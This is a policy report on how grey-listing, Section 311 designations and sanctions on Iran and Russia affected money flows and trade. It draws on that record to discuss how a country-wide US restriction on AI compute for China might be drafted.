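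Official warnings can also lead banks to drop customers, which is known as de-risking. According to Collin and colleagues, a warning raises the fine that a bank can expect if its checks miss something, so the bank has to spend more on checks. They cite a British bank that estimated that enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent relationship that normally cost no more than £2,400. That can easily be more than a relationship with a small bank in a poor country earns. US regulators' penalties in this field reached $15 billion in 2014, of which BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion.

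US banks also withdraw from banks that Treasury has not targeted. US embassy staff and a representative of one targeted bank told GAO that the effects had continued after Treasury withdrew its proposal. A number of US banks had avoided every bank in that country since the action, although Treasury had named only one or two. American businesspeople there heard from their bankers that the banks were leaving because of Section 311. A foreign banker said unclear standards kept US banks from knowing how much checking would be enough, so they left whether or not they thought a particular bank was clean.

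### What happens to money after a grey-listing

FATF now maintains a black list of countries that do not cooperate and a grey list, published three times a year, of countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses under its supervision. Grey-listing does not restrict any transaction, so if money stops coming, private firms must be choosing to stay away. The grey list is therefore the best available test of de-risking without legal restrictions.

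Most of the research estimates some version of one equation:

flow = country's usual level + worldwide conditions + δ × listed + controls + error

Here "listed" equals 1 in the period around the listing and 0 otherwise, and δ is the change in money flows associated with being listed. This effect is hard to isolate because FATF lists countries for having weak institutions, which discourage investors regardless of any list. The controls are meant to remove the effect of weak institutions, and there are many possible controls, such as US interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings.

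Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, chose their controls from 2,842 candidates using lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero. They ran it once to find variables that predict capital flows and again to find those that predict listing, and kept both sets. Using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, 28 of which had been grey-listed, they found that capital inflows fell after grey-listing by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%), or about 1.9% of annual GDP for each quarter the effect lasts. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other lending all fell by similar amounts.

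This estimate is probably too high. Only 0.7% of the observations came from quarters around a listing, and the result depends on how many of those quarters are included. Including one quarter on either side of the announcement gives 4.8%, while including four gives 8.2%. Kida and Paetzold's simpler event study also shows inflows falling sharply and then recovering within a few quarters.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) covers more listings, with data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, from 2000 to 2024, though the data are sparse in the earliest and latest years. It repeats the lasso approach and then uses a more flexible one, in which random forests (averages of many decision trees) predict both the money flows and the listing, and the unexplained parts of the two are compared. By this method, bank inflows fell by 1.8% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows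 by 2.3%.

They also tested whether flows changed in the quarter of publication beyond the existing trend, since FATF's evaluation takes a year or more and banks had often seen a listing coming. Bank inflows fell by a further 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43%. The drop disappeared when they assigned countries false listing dates, chosen from other FATF publication dates. Their explanation is that many banks' compliance software contains a table of country risk, which staff update when FATF publishes. The software then diverts some payments from automatic processing to a person, who takes longer and costs more.

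The estimated cost of being grey-listed is about 1% of annual GDP, counting both lost inflows and extra outflows. Emerging and developing economies lost about twice as much in inflows as advanced ones. Economies more open to trade and foreign capital also lost more. The estimate covers only formal channels, so if some of the money moved into cash or cryptocurrency, the true loss was smaller.

Collin and colleagues measured the number of payments, not their value. Grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not consistently change. The drop came from countries outside FATF, whose payments to listed countries fell by about a quarter. Payments from FATF members, including the United States, did not fall. The researchers suggest that banks in countries with weak institutions cannot check clients cheaply, so they drop them sooner.

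### Why some studies find nothing

Balakina and colleagues used annual data on 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found that listing generally had no effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims. Listing can frighten banks off, but it can also advertise a country to people who want secrecy, and the two effects may cancel out. Annual data could also have hidden a real effect, because a sharp fall that reverses after two quarters barely registers in a year's total.

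Case-Ruchala and Nance re-examined an influential 2019 result by the political scientist Julia Morse, who reported that listing cut a country's cross-border bank liabilities by about 15%. Morse had compiled data on 47 listed countries, but the software dropped those that lacked figures for one or more of the controls, leaving only 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls, the effect in those 10 countries was almost unchanged, at about 14%. They then included all 47 countries, and the effect shrank to 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment.

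That result seriously undermines the 15% figure but is weaker evidence against the idea that listing matters. The full sample has no controls for a country's circumstances. Lagarda and Verastegui also found no significant effect on bank inflows before they added controls, so a null result in the full sample is roughly what we would expect if their account is right. Case-Ruchala and Nance also studied the total balance outstanding, while the other authors studied the flow of new money. If a country's cross-border bank balance is worth 30% of its annual GDP, a fall in bank inflows of 1.8% of quarterly GDP would reduce the balance by about 1.5% in a quarter. Two such quarters would lower it by 3%, which happens to match Case-Ruchala and Nance's estimate, and their margin of error is nearly four points either way.

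| Study | What it measures | Countries | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows, quarterly | 81, of which 28 listed | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows, quarterly | 86, of which 45 listed | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments received, monthly | Up to 225 | Down 7–10% |
| Balakina and colleagues | Growth of foreign banks' claims, annual | 126 | No general effect |
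| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Stock of cross-border bank liabilities, quarterly | All 47 listed countries, plus unlisted ones | Down 3%, not distinguishable from zero |

Listing probably moderately reduces the money coming into a country, mainly in poorer and more open economies. Studies with frequent data and more controls tend to find this effect, while others tend not to. The timing is less clear, because Kida and Paetzold find that capital recovers within a few quarters, whereas Collin and colleagues find that the number of payments falls most a year or more after listing. Both could be right, since a few large investors may return while banks are still closing small accounts, but nobody has tested this.

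Listing may change what governments do even where it doesn't change flows of money. Case-Ruchala and Nance did not overturn another of Morse's findings, that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted ones. They also quote a German finance ministry official who insisted that the lists cause financial harm but answered "It's simply believed" when asked for an example.

### After a country leaves the list

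After FATF takes a country off the grey list for carrying out its plan, only part of the lost money returns. Lagarda and Verastegui repeated their publication-date test for delisting and found that bank inflows rose by about 0.76% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by about 0.86%. The rebound is 40–70% of the original drop, depending on the flow. They attribute the incomplete recovery to fixed costs. A bank can close an account in a day, but to reopen it, the bank must repeat all the checks for a client that was already barely profitable.

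The window is only four quarters on each side, so the missing 30–60% might return later. The case histories suggest that some of it takes years. US banks were still avoiding a country's banks after Treasury had withdrawn its proposal, and in 2007 commercial banks would not move the $25 million for North Korea even when the US government asked them to. Compute suppliers will probably also be slow to return after a government lifts a country-wide restriction, which makes an offer to lift it worth less to the target. The restriction will also keep having an effect for a while after the government wants it to end.

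### Which targets gave way

Ukraine, Nauru, Latvia and Macau changed their laws after a designation. All had small economies, and their banks depended on dollar accounts at US banks that had little to lose by dropping them. They could also satisfy Washington with legislation that threatened nobody in power, except perhaps the owners of a few banks. Iran and North Korea had little dollar access left to lose, and Washington wanted them to give up weapons programmes they thought essential. Two cases are too few to show which factor mattered more. Burma's case suggests the size of the demand matters a good deal, because Burma met the banking standard and stayed on the list anyway.

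China does not resemble any of the countries that complied. Its economy is so large that Kida and Paetzold left it out of their sample, and the United States has not named a law that China could pass to regain access to chips. The record therefore provides almost no evidence that a country-wide designation would coerce China.

The measures have a better record as constraints, since US banks dropped the targets at once in every case GAO studied. But the banks did so because the targets were small clients who had become expensive to check. Treasury relied on that to some extent, and in one country it chose smaller banks to avoid undermining the financial system. A Chinese cloud company that wants to spend billions of dollars on chips is a much larger client. Its suppliers can afford extensive checks, and they have every reason to wait for the final rule and then sell whatever it still allows.

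## The record of cutting Iran and Russia off from international banking

Iran and Russia are better comparisons for a restriction on China than Nauru or Latvia. Both have large economies and strong armed forces, and their governments were prepared to accept heavy losses for policies they cared about. Both lost most of their access to dollar payments and much of their access to SWIFT. Neither is a close match, since China's economy is about eight times the size of Russia's, but the two cases cover enough years to show how a large sanctioned country responds after the initial shock.

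Iranian oil exports after 2018 and Russian imports of electronics after 2022 roughly followed the usual account of sanctions, in which the target takes a sharp loss early, adapts, and from then on pays more for what it buys. The account fits some other parts of the record poorly.

### Iran up to the nuclear deal

The United States had long barred its own banks from most dealings with Iran, so any further pressure had to come from getting foreign firms to cut ties too. It used secondary sanctions, which are threats to punish foreign firms for doing business with the target. For a foreign bank, the punishment is a restriction on its US correspondent accounts, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. From 2012, banks that dealt with Iran's central bank risked this punishment under US law. That year the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, a Belgian company that must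 obey EU law, disconnected about 30 Iranian banks.

Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.2 million barrels a day to 1 million, according to *Sanction or Financial Crisis?* (2019), and its economy shrank by 7.4% in 2012. In 2014 the economy grew by 4.6%. Iran had rewritten its oil contracts and offered discounts to new buyers, which helped, but it had also signed an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013 that eased some of the sanctions. Oil exports stayed far below their old level until the full agreement took effect in January 2016, so sanctions relief probably helped the recovery more than Iran's own changes did.

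Economists disagree about how much Iran lost to sanctions. One method estimates the loss as the gap between Iran's economy and a "synthetic" Iran, a weighted average of other countries whose economies moved like Iran's before the sanctions. A 2017 paper by the economist Gharehgozli used this method and put the loss at up to 17% of GDP between 2011 and 2014. Bourse & Bazaar's *The Simple Reason Iran's Economy Stopped Growing* sharply criticizes such comparisons. It questions whether countries like Bahrain or Kuwait reveal anything about Iran, and suggests that looking at Iran's own earlier growth would work as well.

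Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, avoided the need for a comparison group. They scored the intensity of sanctions in each quarter from 0 to 1 by how much six leading newspapers wrote about them, and then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

growth = a + λ × (last quarter's growth) + ψ₀ × (sanctions now) + ψ₁ × (sanctions last quarter) + oil prices and world conditions + error

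If sanctions stay at intensity s, the growth rate eventually changes by s × (ψ₀ + ψ₁) / (1 − λ), which is negative because the ψ terms are negative. They concluded that Iran would have grown by 4–5% a year from 1989 without sanctions, when it actually grew by 3%. After 30 years, growth of 4% a year leaves an economy a third larger than growth of 3% would, and growth of 5% leaves it nearly 80% larger.

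Laudati and Pesaran also found that output falls within three to six months of new sanctions and that the economy then adapts "reasonably quickly". This adaptation amounts to a recovery only if the sanctions are temporary. If they stay, the equation implies that growth remains lower for as long as they do, so output falls further and further below what it would have been without them.

According to Bourse & Bazaar, some Iranian social media users have also misread Laudati and Pesaran's results to mean that sanctions explain only 20% of Iran's economic problems. Laudati and Pesaran did find that about 83% of the variation in output growth remained unexplained after they allowed for sanctions. But that figure measures quarter-to-quarter swings, and a steady drag could greatly reduce output while explaining few of them. The 1–2 point estimate has a different weakness, which is that it includes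 the effects of corruption and mismanagement that sanctions encouraged. Laudati and Pesaran could not separate these from the effects of what Iran would have had anyway.

Iran adapted mainly by selling to different countries. Another study that Laudati and Pesaran cite found that exporters redirected two-thirds of the non-oil goods under sanctions to other countries between 2006 and 2011, and that large exporters suffered less than small ones. China, Iraq and Turkey became more important customers. Oil and gas fell from 96% of exports in 1979 to about 60% in 2018. Laudati (2023), in *Evidence and Policy Implications of Sanctions in the Long Run*, adds that exclusion from foreign markets pushed Iran to develop its own products. The best-known examples are an online shop, a taxi app and an app store. They faced no foreign rivals at home and did not depend on a component that only a few foreign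 firms could make.

The political result was the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium. This is probably the best example of financial sanctions coercing a sizeable state. Laudati and Pesaran credit the breadth of the sanctions, the number of countries taking part and the arrival of a new president, Hassan Rouhani. It must also have helped that the deal let Iran keep a small enrichment programme, which made the demand acceptable to its leaders.

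Iran gained less from the deal than it expected. Many foreign banks and companies stayed away because some US sanctions remained and because they distrusted Iranian banks. US banks had similarly kept avoiding countries after Treasury dropped its Section 311 cases against them.

### Iran since 2018

In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and restored its sanctions over European objections. European companies and banks pulled out of Iran anyway, and SWIFT again suspended several Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell from roughly 2.5 million barrels a day to below half a million at their lowest in 2019 and 2020. By 2024 they were back to around 1.5 million, nearly all of it going to China at a discount. The buyers were mostly small independent refineries with little business in the United States to lose.

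The American sanctions of 2018 produced no new agreement. Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 deal in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021, much closer to weapons grade than before. The sanctions did about as much financial damage as the joint ones of 2012, but the United States now wanted far more and had just shown that it might withdraw any relief it offered.

War began in February 2026, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports that spring. Hilotin, in *Iran oil exports collapse*, put the fall in exports at 89% by early June. Iran loaded no crude onto tankers in September or October, and only 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day were still reaching the market through Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026). The blockade caused this drop, after six years of banking sanctions had left most of the trade with China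 running. Iran still exports some cooking gas to Asia, oil by road to Iraq and refinery feedstock to the United Arab Emirates, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea*.

Even the blockade had not brought major concessions by November. In May the CIA had reportedly estimated that Iran could hold out for three or four more months before severe hardship, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Moves to Further Increase Economic Pressure on Iranian Oil Trade*. (A temporary agreement in June, which reopened the Strait of Hormuz for a while, may have bought Iran some time.)

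In August the U.S. Treasury added a financial campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. Its announcement, *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, offered Iran a choice between isolation and "a path to reintegration with the global economy", and exposed foreign firms to secondary sanctions if they work in Iran's digital assets, technology, gold, aviation or shipping. A review by the law firm Debevoise, *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), noted that Treasury had announced few new sanctions by 1 September. The campaign was mostly an attempt to frighten Iran's remaining partners, with Treasury telling each country which Iranian business to close and by when.

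The review also covers a new Section 311 case, in which FinCEN proposed to cut off five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. FinCEN had identified more than 100 suspected Iranian front companies that moved about $1.8 billion through accounts at the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. So Iran still had a route to dollars through another country's bank more than a decade after the first SWIFT cutoff.

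### Russia in 2014 and 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU stopped Russia's big state banks from borrowing long-term in Western markets and withheld technology for Arctic, deepwater and shale oil. Russian banks generally kept their dollar accounts and SWIFT connections. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) later estimated that these sanctions reduced Russia's growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year up to 2018, less than the fall in oil prices did.

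The larger effect of the mild sanctions imposed on Russia from 2014 may have been to warn it. Western politicians talked openly that year of disconnecting Russia from SWIFT, and Russia's central bank began to build its own financial messaging system. It also set up a domestic card network and moved much of its reserves out of dollars. Russia had eight years to prepare before the severe sanctions of 2022.

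The severe sanctions on Russia came within days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and blocked dealings with several of the country's largest banks. SWIFT disconnected seven banks in March and Sberbank, the biggest, in June. The cutoff was never complete. Gazprombank kept its access so that Europe could pay for gas, and Free Russia Foundation's *The evolution of the US–Russia sanctions regime* counts 200 smaller banks that were still connected in 2025. The foundation, an advocacy group, wants them all disconnected.

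The rouble plunged and more than 1,000 foreign firms left. FDD's *Winning the Race of the Red Queen* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions, describes how Russia's finance officials stopped the run with capital controls, high interest rates and intervention in the currency market. By the summer the economy had stabilised.

### What the forecasts missed

In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year and by a further 2.3% in 2023. The first official estimate showed a 2.1% contraction in 2022, and later revisions made it smaller. Free Russia Foundation reports growth of 3.6% in 2023 and 4.3% in 2024.

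The forecasters were badly wrong, but their error doesn't show that the sanctions had little effect. Russia kept selling oil and gas at very high prices through most of 2022, then spent heavily on the war. Producing weapons adds to GDP even if the army uses them up a month later. The government also drew on its savings, and the liquid part of its National Wealth Fund fell from $116.5 billion in February 2022 to under $53 billion in July 2025.

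Growth then slowed to about 1% in 2025. Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin put growth at 0.8% for January to September and forecast a total of over 11% for four years. Those years are presumably 2023 to 2026, which leaves out the fall in 2022. Measured from 2021, average growth would be a little under 2% a year. Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026) reports that the IMF expects growth of 0.9% in both 2026 and 2027, even with support from high energy prices and defence spending.

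Russia's economy suffered a mild loss in the first year, did well in the next two, and weakened in the fourth and fifth. This is nearly the reverse of a sharp early loss followed by adaptation. Sanctions may explain some of the weakness, but so may a shortage of workers, high interest rates and Ukrainian strikes on oil facilities.

### Trade and restricted electronics

Trade figures are closer to what the sanctions directly targeted. According to the Free Russia Foundation, trade between the United States and Russia fell from $36 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2024, and EU imports from Russia fell by 78%.

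These falls don't show how much trade Russia lost overall. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of sanctions on trade in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, which introduces the database's fourth release. They used a gravity model, the standard tool for this, which predicts trade between two countries from how much the exporter sells to everyone, how much the importer buys from everyone, and how closely the two are normally linked by distance, history and other factors. The effect of sanctions is the shortfall from that prediction.

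Using trade data up to 2023, Yalcin and colleagues found that sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them, but by a relatively small amount on average. The effect varied widely between countries, even within the EU. Meanwhile, Russia's direct trade costs with India, China and Turkey fell. The researchers suggest this may offset the Western sanctions and could even leave Russia better off.

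A gravity model infers trade costs from the amount of trade. If India buys far more Russian oil because Russia has cut its price, some of the discount may therefore look like a fall in trade costs, even though Russia is earning less per barrel.

The evidence on electronics is the most relevant to a compute restriction. Russia's imports of restricted components fell steeply in spring 2022, then rose again as suppliers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and Central Asia replaced or resold what Western firms no longer shipped. The Kyiv School of Economics, which tracks Russian customs records, found that by 2023 Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", the items most useful for weapons, were only about 10% below their pre-invasion value. Free Russia Foundation reports more than 200,000 shipments of restricted microelectronics between 2022 and early 2024, and American-made chips in Russian cruise missiles.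 It also reports that Russia's trade has grown by 445% with Armenia and 284% with Kyrgyzstan since 2021, far more than those countries' own needs could explain.

The dollar value of Russia's battlefield-goods imports overstates their recovery because prices rose. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for export-controlled goods rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for others between 2021 and 2024. If Russia had paid 87% more for all its battlefield goods, spending 10% less would have bought about half as many (0.9 / 1.87 = 0.48). This estimate is very rough because Russia also bought from other countries and the two figures cover different goods and years. Tracking a compute restriction by the dollar value of chip imports would have the same problem.

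The two advocacy reports reach different conclusions from much the same facts. Free Russia Foundation concludes that sanctions are working because they have reduced Russia's ability to wage war. FDD judges that they failed at their main task of keeping the means of war out of hostile hands. It notes that US officials only settled on that aim during 2022, after first speaking of punishing Russia for the invasion. Both could be right, since Russia's arms industry paid more and got less but kept producing.

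### The substitutes and their limits

SPFS, the messaging system that Russia's central bank began building in 2014, carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money. It works as a replacement for SWIFT inside Russia. In early 2024 it had about 160 participants in 20 countries abroad, compared with more than 11,000 institutions on SWIFT. The EU has since forbidden EU banks operating outside Russia to connect to SPFS.

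China's CIPS, launched in 2015, settles payments in yuan. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024. CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, handles that much in under three weeks. Many CIPS payments still begin with a SWIFT message.

Buyers paid for almost none of Russia's exports in yuan before the invasion, but for about a third by 2023. However, Chinese banks need dollars too, and the yuan system worked only as long as the banks using it were not afraid of losing access to them. In December 2023 the United States threatened to restrict the correspondent accounts of foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. During 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods. Russian importers turned to small regional banks and middlemen, who charged commissions of several per cent.

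Yuan can at least be spent on Chinese goods, but Russia accumulated rupees from oil sales to India and for a time could find little to spend them on.

Iran's version is older and more improvised. Its central bank oversees dozens of exchange houses and "rahbar companies", which are affiliates of Iranian banks (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). In outline, they practice nesting on a national scale, using front companies with ordinary bank accounts in places such as Dubai and Hong Kong. A buyer of Iranian oil pays one front company, another pays Iran's foreign suppliers, and the exchange house balances the accounts at home. FinCEN identified nearly $15 billion of suspected activity between January 2025 and August 2026, or about $9 billion a year. Treasury sanctioned two dozen exchange houses and front companies in November, but a new front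 company costs very little to set up. Iran continues to pay fees, middlemen steal or lose some of its money, and banks close some of its accounts.

Cryptocurrency is the newest route around the banking restrictions. A7, a Russian payments company part-owned by the state bank Promsvyazbank, launched a rouble-backed token called A7A5 in early 2025 through a firm in Kyrgyzstan. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $93 billion of transfers in the token's first year. The amount of foreign trade it paid for must be smaller, because the same token can change hands many times. Few foreign suppliers want a rouble token, so users generally swap it for one pegged to the dollar, which the company that issued it can freeze. The U.S. Treasury says its actions against Iran in 2026 led to the freezing of nearly half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency.

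### Whether the pattern holds

| Episode | Early loss | Later course | Early loss, then costly adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian oil exports, 2012–15 | More than half | Stayed low until the nuclear deal | No |
| Iranian oil exports, 2018–25 | About four-fifths | Back to roughly 60% of the old level, at a discount | Yes |
| Iranian growth, 1989–2019 | Output fell within 3–6 months of new sanctions | Growth 1–2 points lower on average | Partly, but the loss accumulated |
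| Russian GDP, 2022–26 | 2% or less | Two good years, then growth of about 1% | No |
| Russian restricted electronics, 2022–24 | Steep | Most of the value back by 2023, at much higher prices | Yes |

The pattern holds best for particular goods and worst for whole economies, because a government can prop up GDP with savings and war spending but can't replace a missing component that way. In the two cases that fit, buyers or sellers outside the sanctioning group were ready to trade. Chinese refineries wanted cheap oil, and Chinese and Hong Kong firms could supply or resell ordinary chips. In 2012 Iran's remaining large customers, including India, Japan and South Korea, were under American pressure to buy less, and exports did not recover.

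AI chips should be harder to replace than the electronics Russia needed. Most of those were ordinary parts that many distributors stock and that missiles use only in small numbers, while a large AI developer needs tens of thousands of the newest processors. But China, where Iran and Russia turned for substitutes, has far more engineers and money than either country.

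## Drafting a country-wide restriction on AI compute

Iran and Russia kept up much of their trade by routing it through third countries that the original sanctions did not cover. A government that restricts compute will have the same problem, and much of the outcome will depend on how it words the rule. It has to pick a legal basis, decide who is covered and what they may not have, and set an amount below which nobody needs a licence. US officials have made each of these choices several times since 2021, and not always the same way.

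| Date | Measure | Who or what it covers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Executive Order 13984 on cloud services | Countries or persons linked to hacking | Needs a regulation before Commerce can use it |
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Buyers located in China | In force, much revised |
| October 2023 | Headquarters rule | Firms based in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operate | In force |
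| January 2024 | Proposed cloud rule under the 2021 order | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Apparently never finished |
| October 2024 | Advance approval for data centres | Vetted data centres abroad | Revised in January 2025 |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | D:5 countries and Macau, by location and headquarters | In force |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Every country, in three tiers | Never enforced; mostly scrapped in November 2026 |
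| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence rule | Chip designers that BIS has not approved | Tightened in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Buyers located in China and Macau | In force |
| May 2026 | Guidance on the headquarters rule | As in October 2023 | Confirmed the older rule |
| November 2026 | Interim final rule on remote access | Data centres that serve D:5 firms, and chip buyers in five more countries | In force since 19 November |

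### The legal basis and the finding

The closest copy of Section 311 is Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. It responded to foreign hackers who rented servers from American cloud companies, used them briefly and moved on before investigators could catch up. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and allowed the Secretary to restrict customers from a whole country. The proposed regulation, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), takes the term "special measures" and most of its procedure from Section 311.

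| Step | Section 311 | Proposed cloud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of the Treasury | Secretary of Commerce |
| Standard | "Reasonable grounds" | "Reasonable grounds" |
| Finding about a country | It is a primary money laundering concern | A "significant number" of people there resell or rent US cloud services that hackers use |
| Factors for a country | Seven | Three: evidence that hackers have obtained US cloud services there, how much hacking comes from there, and how well it cooperates with US investigators |
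| Costs to weigh | US firms' competitiveness, legitimate business, the payment system, security and foreign policy | US firms' competitiveness, legitimate business, supply chains, public health, police work, security and foreign policy |
| Measures | Five | Two: one against a country, one against a person |
| Procedure for the strictest measure | Proposed rule, public comment, final rule | Published determination, in force 30 days later |

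The copy keeps Section 311's odd treatment of legitimate business. Commerce would have to consider legitimate customers before making a finding against a single foreign reseller, but for a country it would have to consider them only when choosing a measure.

The cloud proposal leaves out one requirement that Treasury must meet, which is to consider whether other countries are taking similar action. This matters more for compute than for dollars, because a company that Amazon turns away can rent Nvidia chips from a Singaporean provider. Some of the 21 people and firms that commented on an early version in 2021 warned Commerce that customers would do this. The proposal would also not count a US company's foreign subsidiary as a US provider.

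The 30-day procedure is probably an improvement on Section 311. GAO found that Treasury could leave a proposed rule pending for years while the proposal ruined the bank concerned. A determination that takes effect in 30 days is harsh, but the target at least gets a decision.

Commerce took comments on the cloud proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Without one, it cannot use either special measure. The proposal also relied on an AI order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for one of its requirements, that cloud companies report foreigners who trained large AI models. The 2021 order remained in effect, so Commerce could still finish the country measure.

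It would be an awkward tool for slowing a country's AI development, though, because the finding is about hacking, and a country with many hackers may have no AI developers worth slowing. China would probably meet the test, but if its government then arrested the hackers, it would have dealt with the conduct behind the finding and would presumably stay cut off anyway. Burma met FATF's standards in 2006 and has remained restricted under Section 311 since.

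For these reasons, or because it was quicker, the US government has used export law instead. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS impose controls without prior notice or comment, and without any finding about a country's conduct. China is covered simply because it is in Country Group D:5.

The part of the November 2026 rule closest to a Section 311 finding is about other countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. These threats against third countries resemble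 the secondary sanctions on Iran's trading partners.

The choice of legal basis also determines how much warning the target gets. The cloud measure has been public since 2021, so anyone who feared it has had more than five years to find another supplier. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS put it on display. The target had no time to stockpile, but nobody outside the government could point out mistakes before the rule became law.

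### Location or headquarters

The first chip controls, in October 2022, applied to shipments to China. A Chinese company could avoid them by having a subsidiary in, say, Singapore buy the chips and use them there. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with a rule it issued in October 2023. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the firm is located.

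A headquarters test can cover firms that few people would think of as Chinese. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which counts as Chinese when it seeks AI chips because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

A rule based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered can also miss firms. The founders of a Chinese start-up can move its headquarters to Singapore, and a Chinese investor with 30% of a foreign company may not be its ultimate parent. The cloud proposal is stricter about ownership. It would require providers to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it. A drafter could use the same test for chips, which would catch more disguised buyers but also many more companies like Volvo.

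The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, or to give it its official title BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the most ambitious attempt to sort the world by country. It had three tiers:

1. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits.
2. Most other countries needed licences, and each had a cap, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, on what ordinary buyers could import. Approved data centre companies could go beyond it.
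3. D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can show a strong reason to grant it.

The middle tier was the new part and caused most of the trouble. It restricted countries the US had no dispute with, because chips might leak through them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute. It argues that the rule might push them towards rival AI technology led by China.

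BIS gave firms until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). That month, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The four months before the compliance date had given industry and foreign governments time to fight it successfully.

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, it unintentionally left sellers of the most powerful chips unsure whether the 2023 headquarters test still applied. For those chips, the rule had moved the test from its old place in the regulations into the worldwide requirement. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) took the position that the test had never lapsed because it was older than the Diffusion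 Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats this as closing an ambiguity, which it did for future sales.

Past sales are harder to write rules for. Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres may go on using chips they already have "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips in late 2025 can't tell whether it may keep using them. The drafters could easily have avoided this confusion by leaving the working rule where it was and writing the contested one separately.

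### Chips, rented compute or model weights

Chips are practical to restrict because they are physical objects with serial numbers and measurable performance, but it is hard to define which chips to restrict. BIS's 2022 definition combined processing power with the speed at which chips exchange data, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but had slower connections. In 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the definition and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and the chip's performance for its size. Nvidia then made the H20. Manufacturers can design chips to meet any published limit, although the H20 was much weaker than the H800.

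A target that cannot buy finished chips may design its own and have a foreign factory make them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a chip input, to the restricted items. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is approved or authorised or the foundry can overcome the presumption in another permitted way. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome it for designers based in the affected countries.

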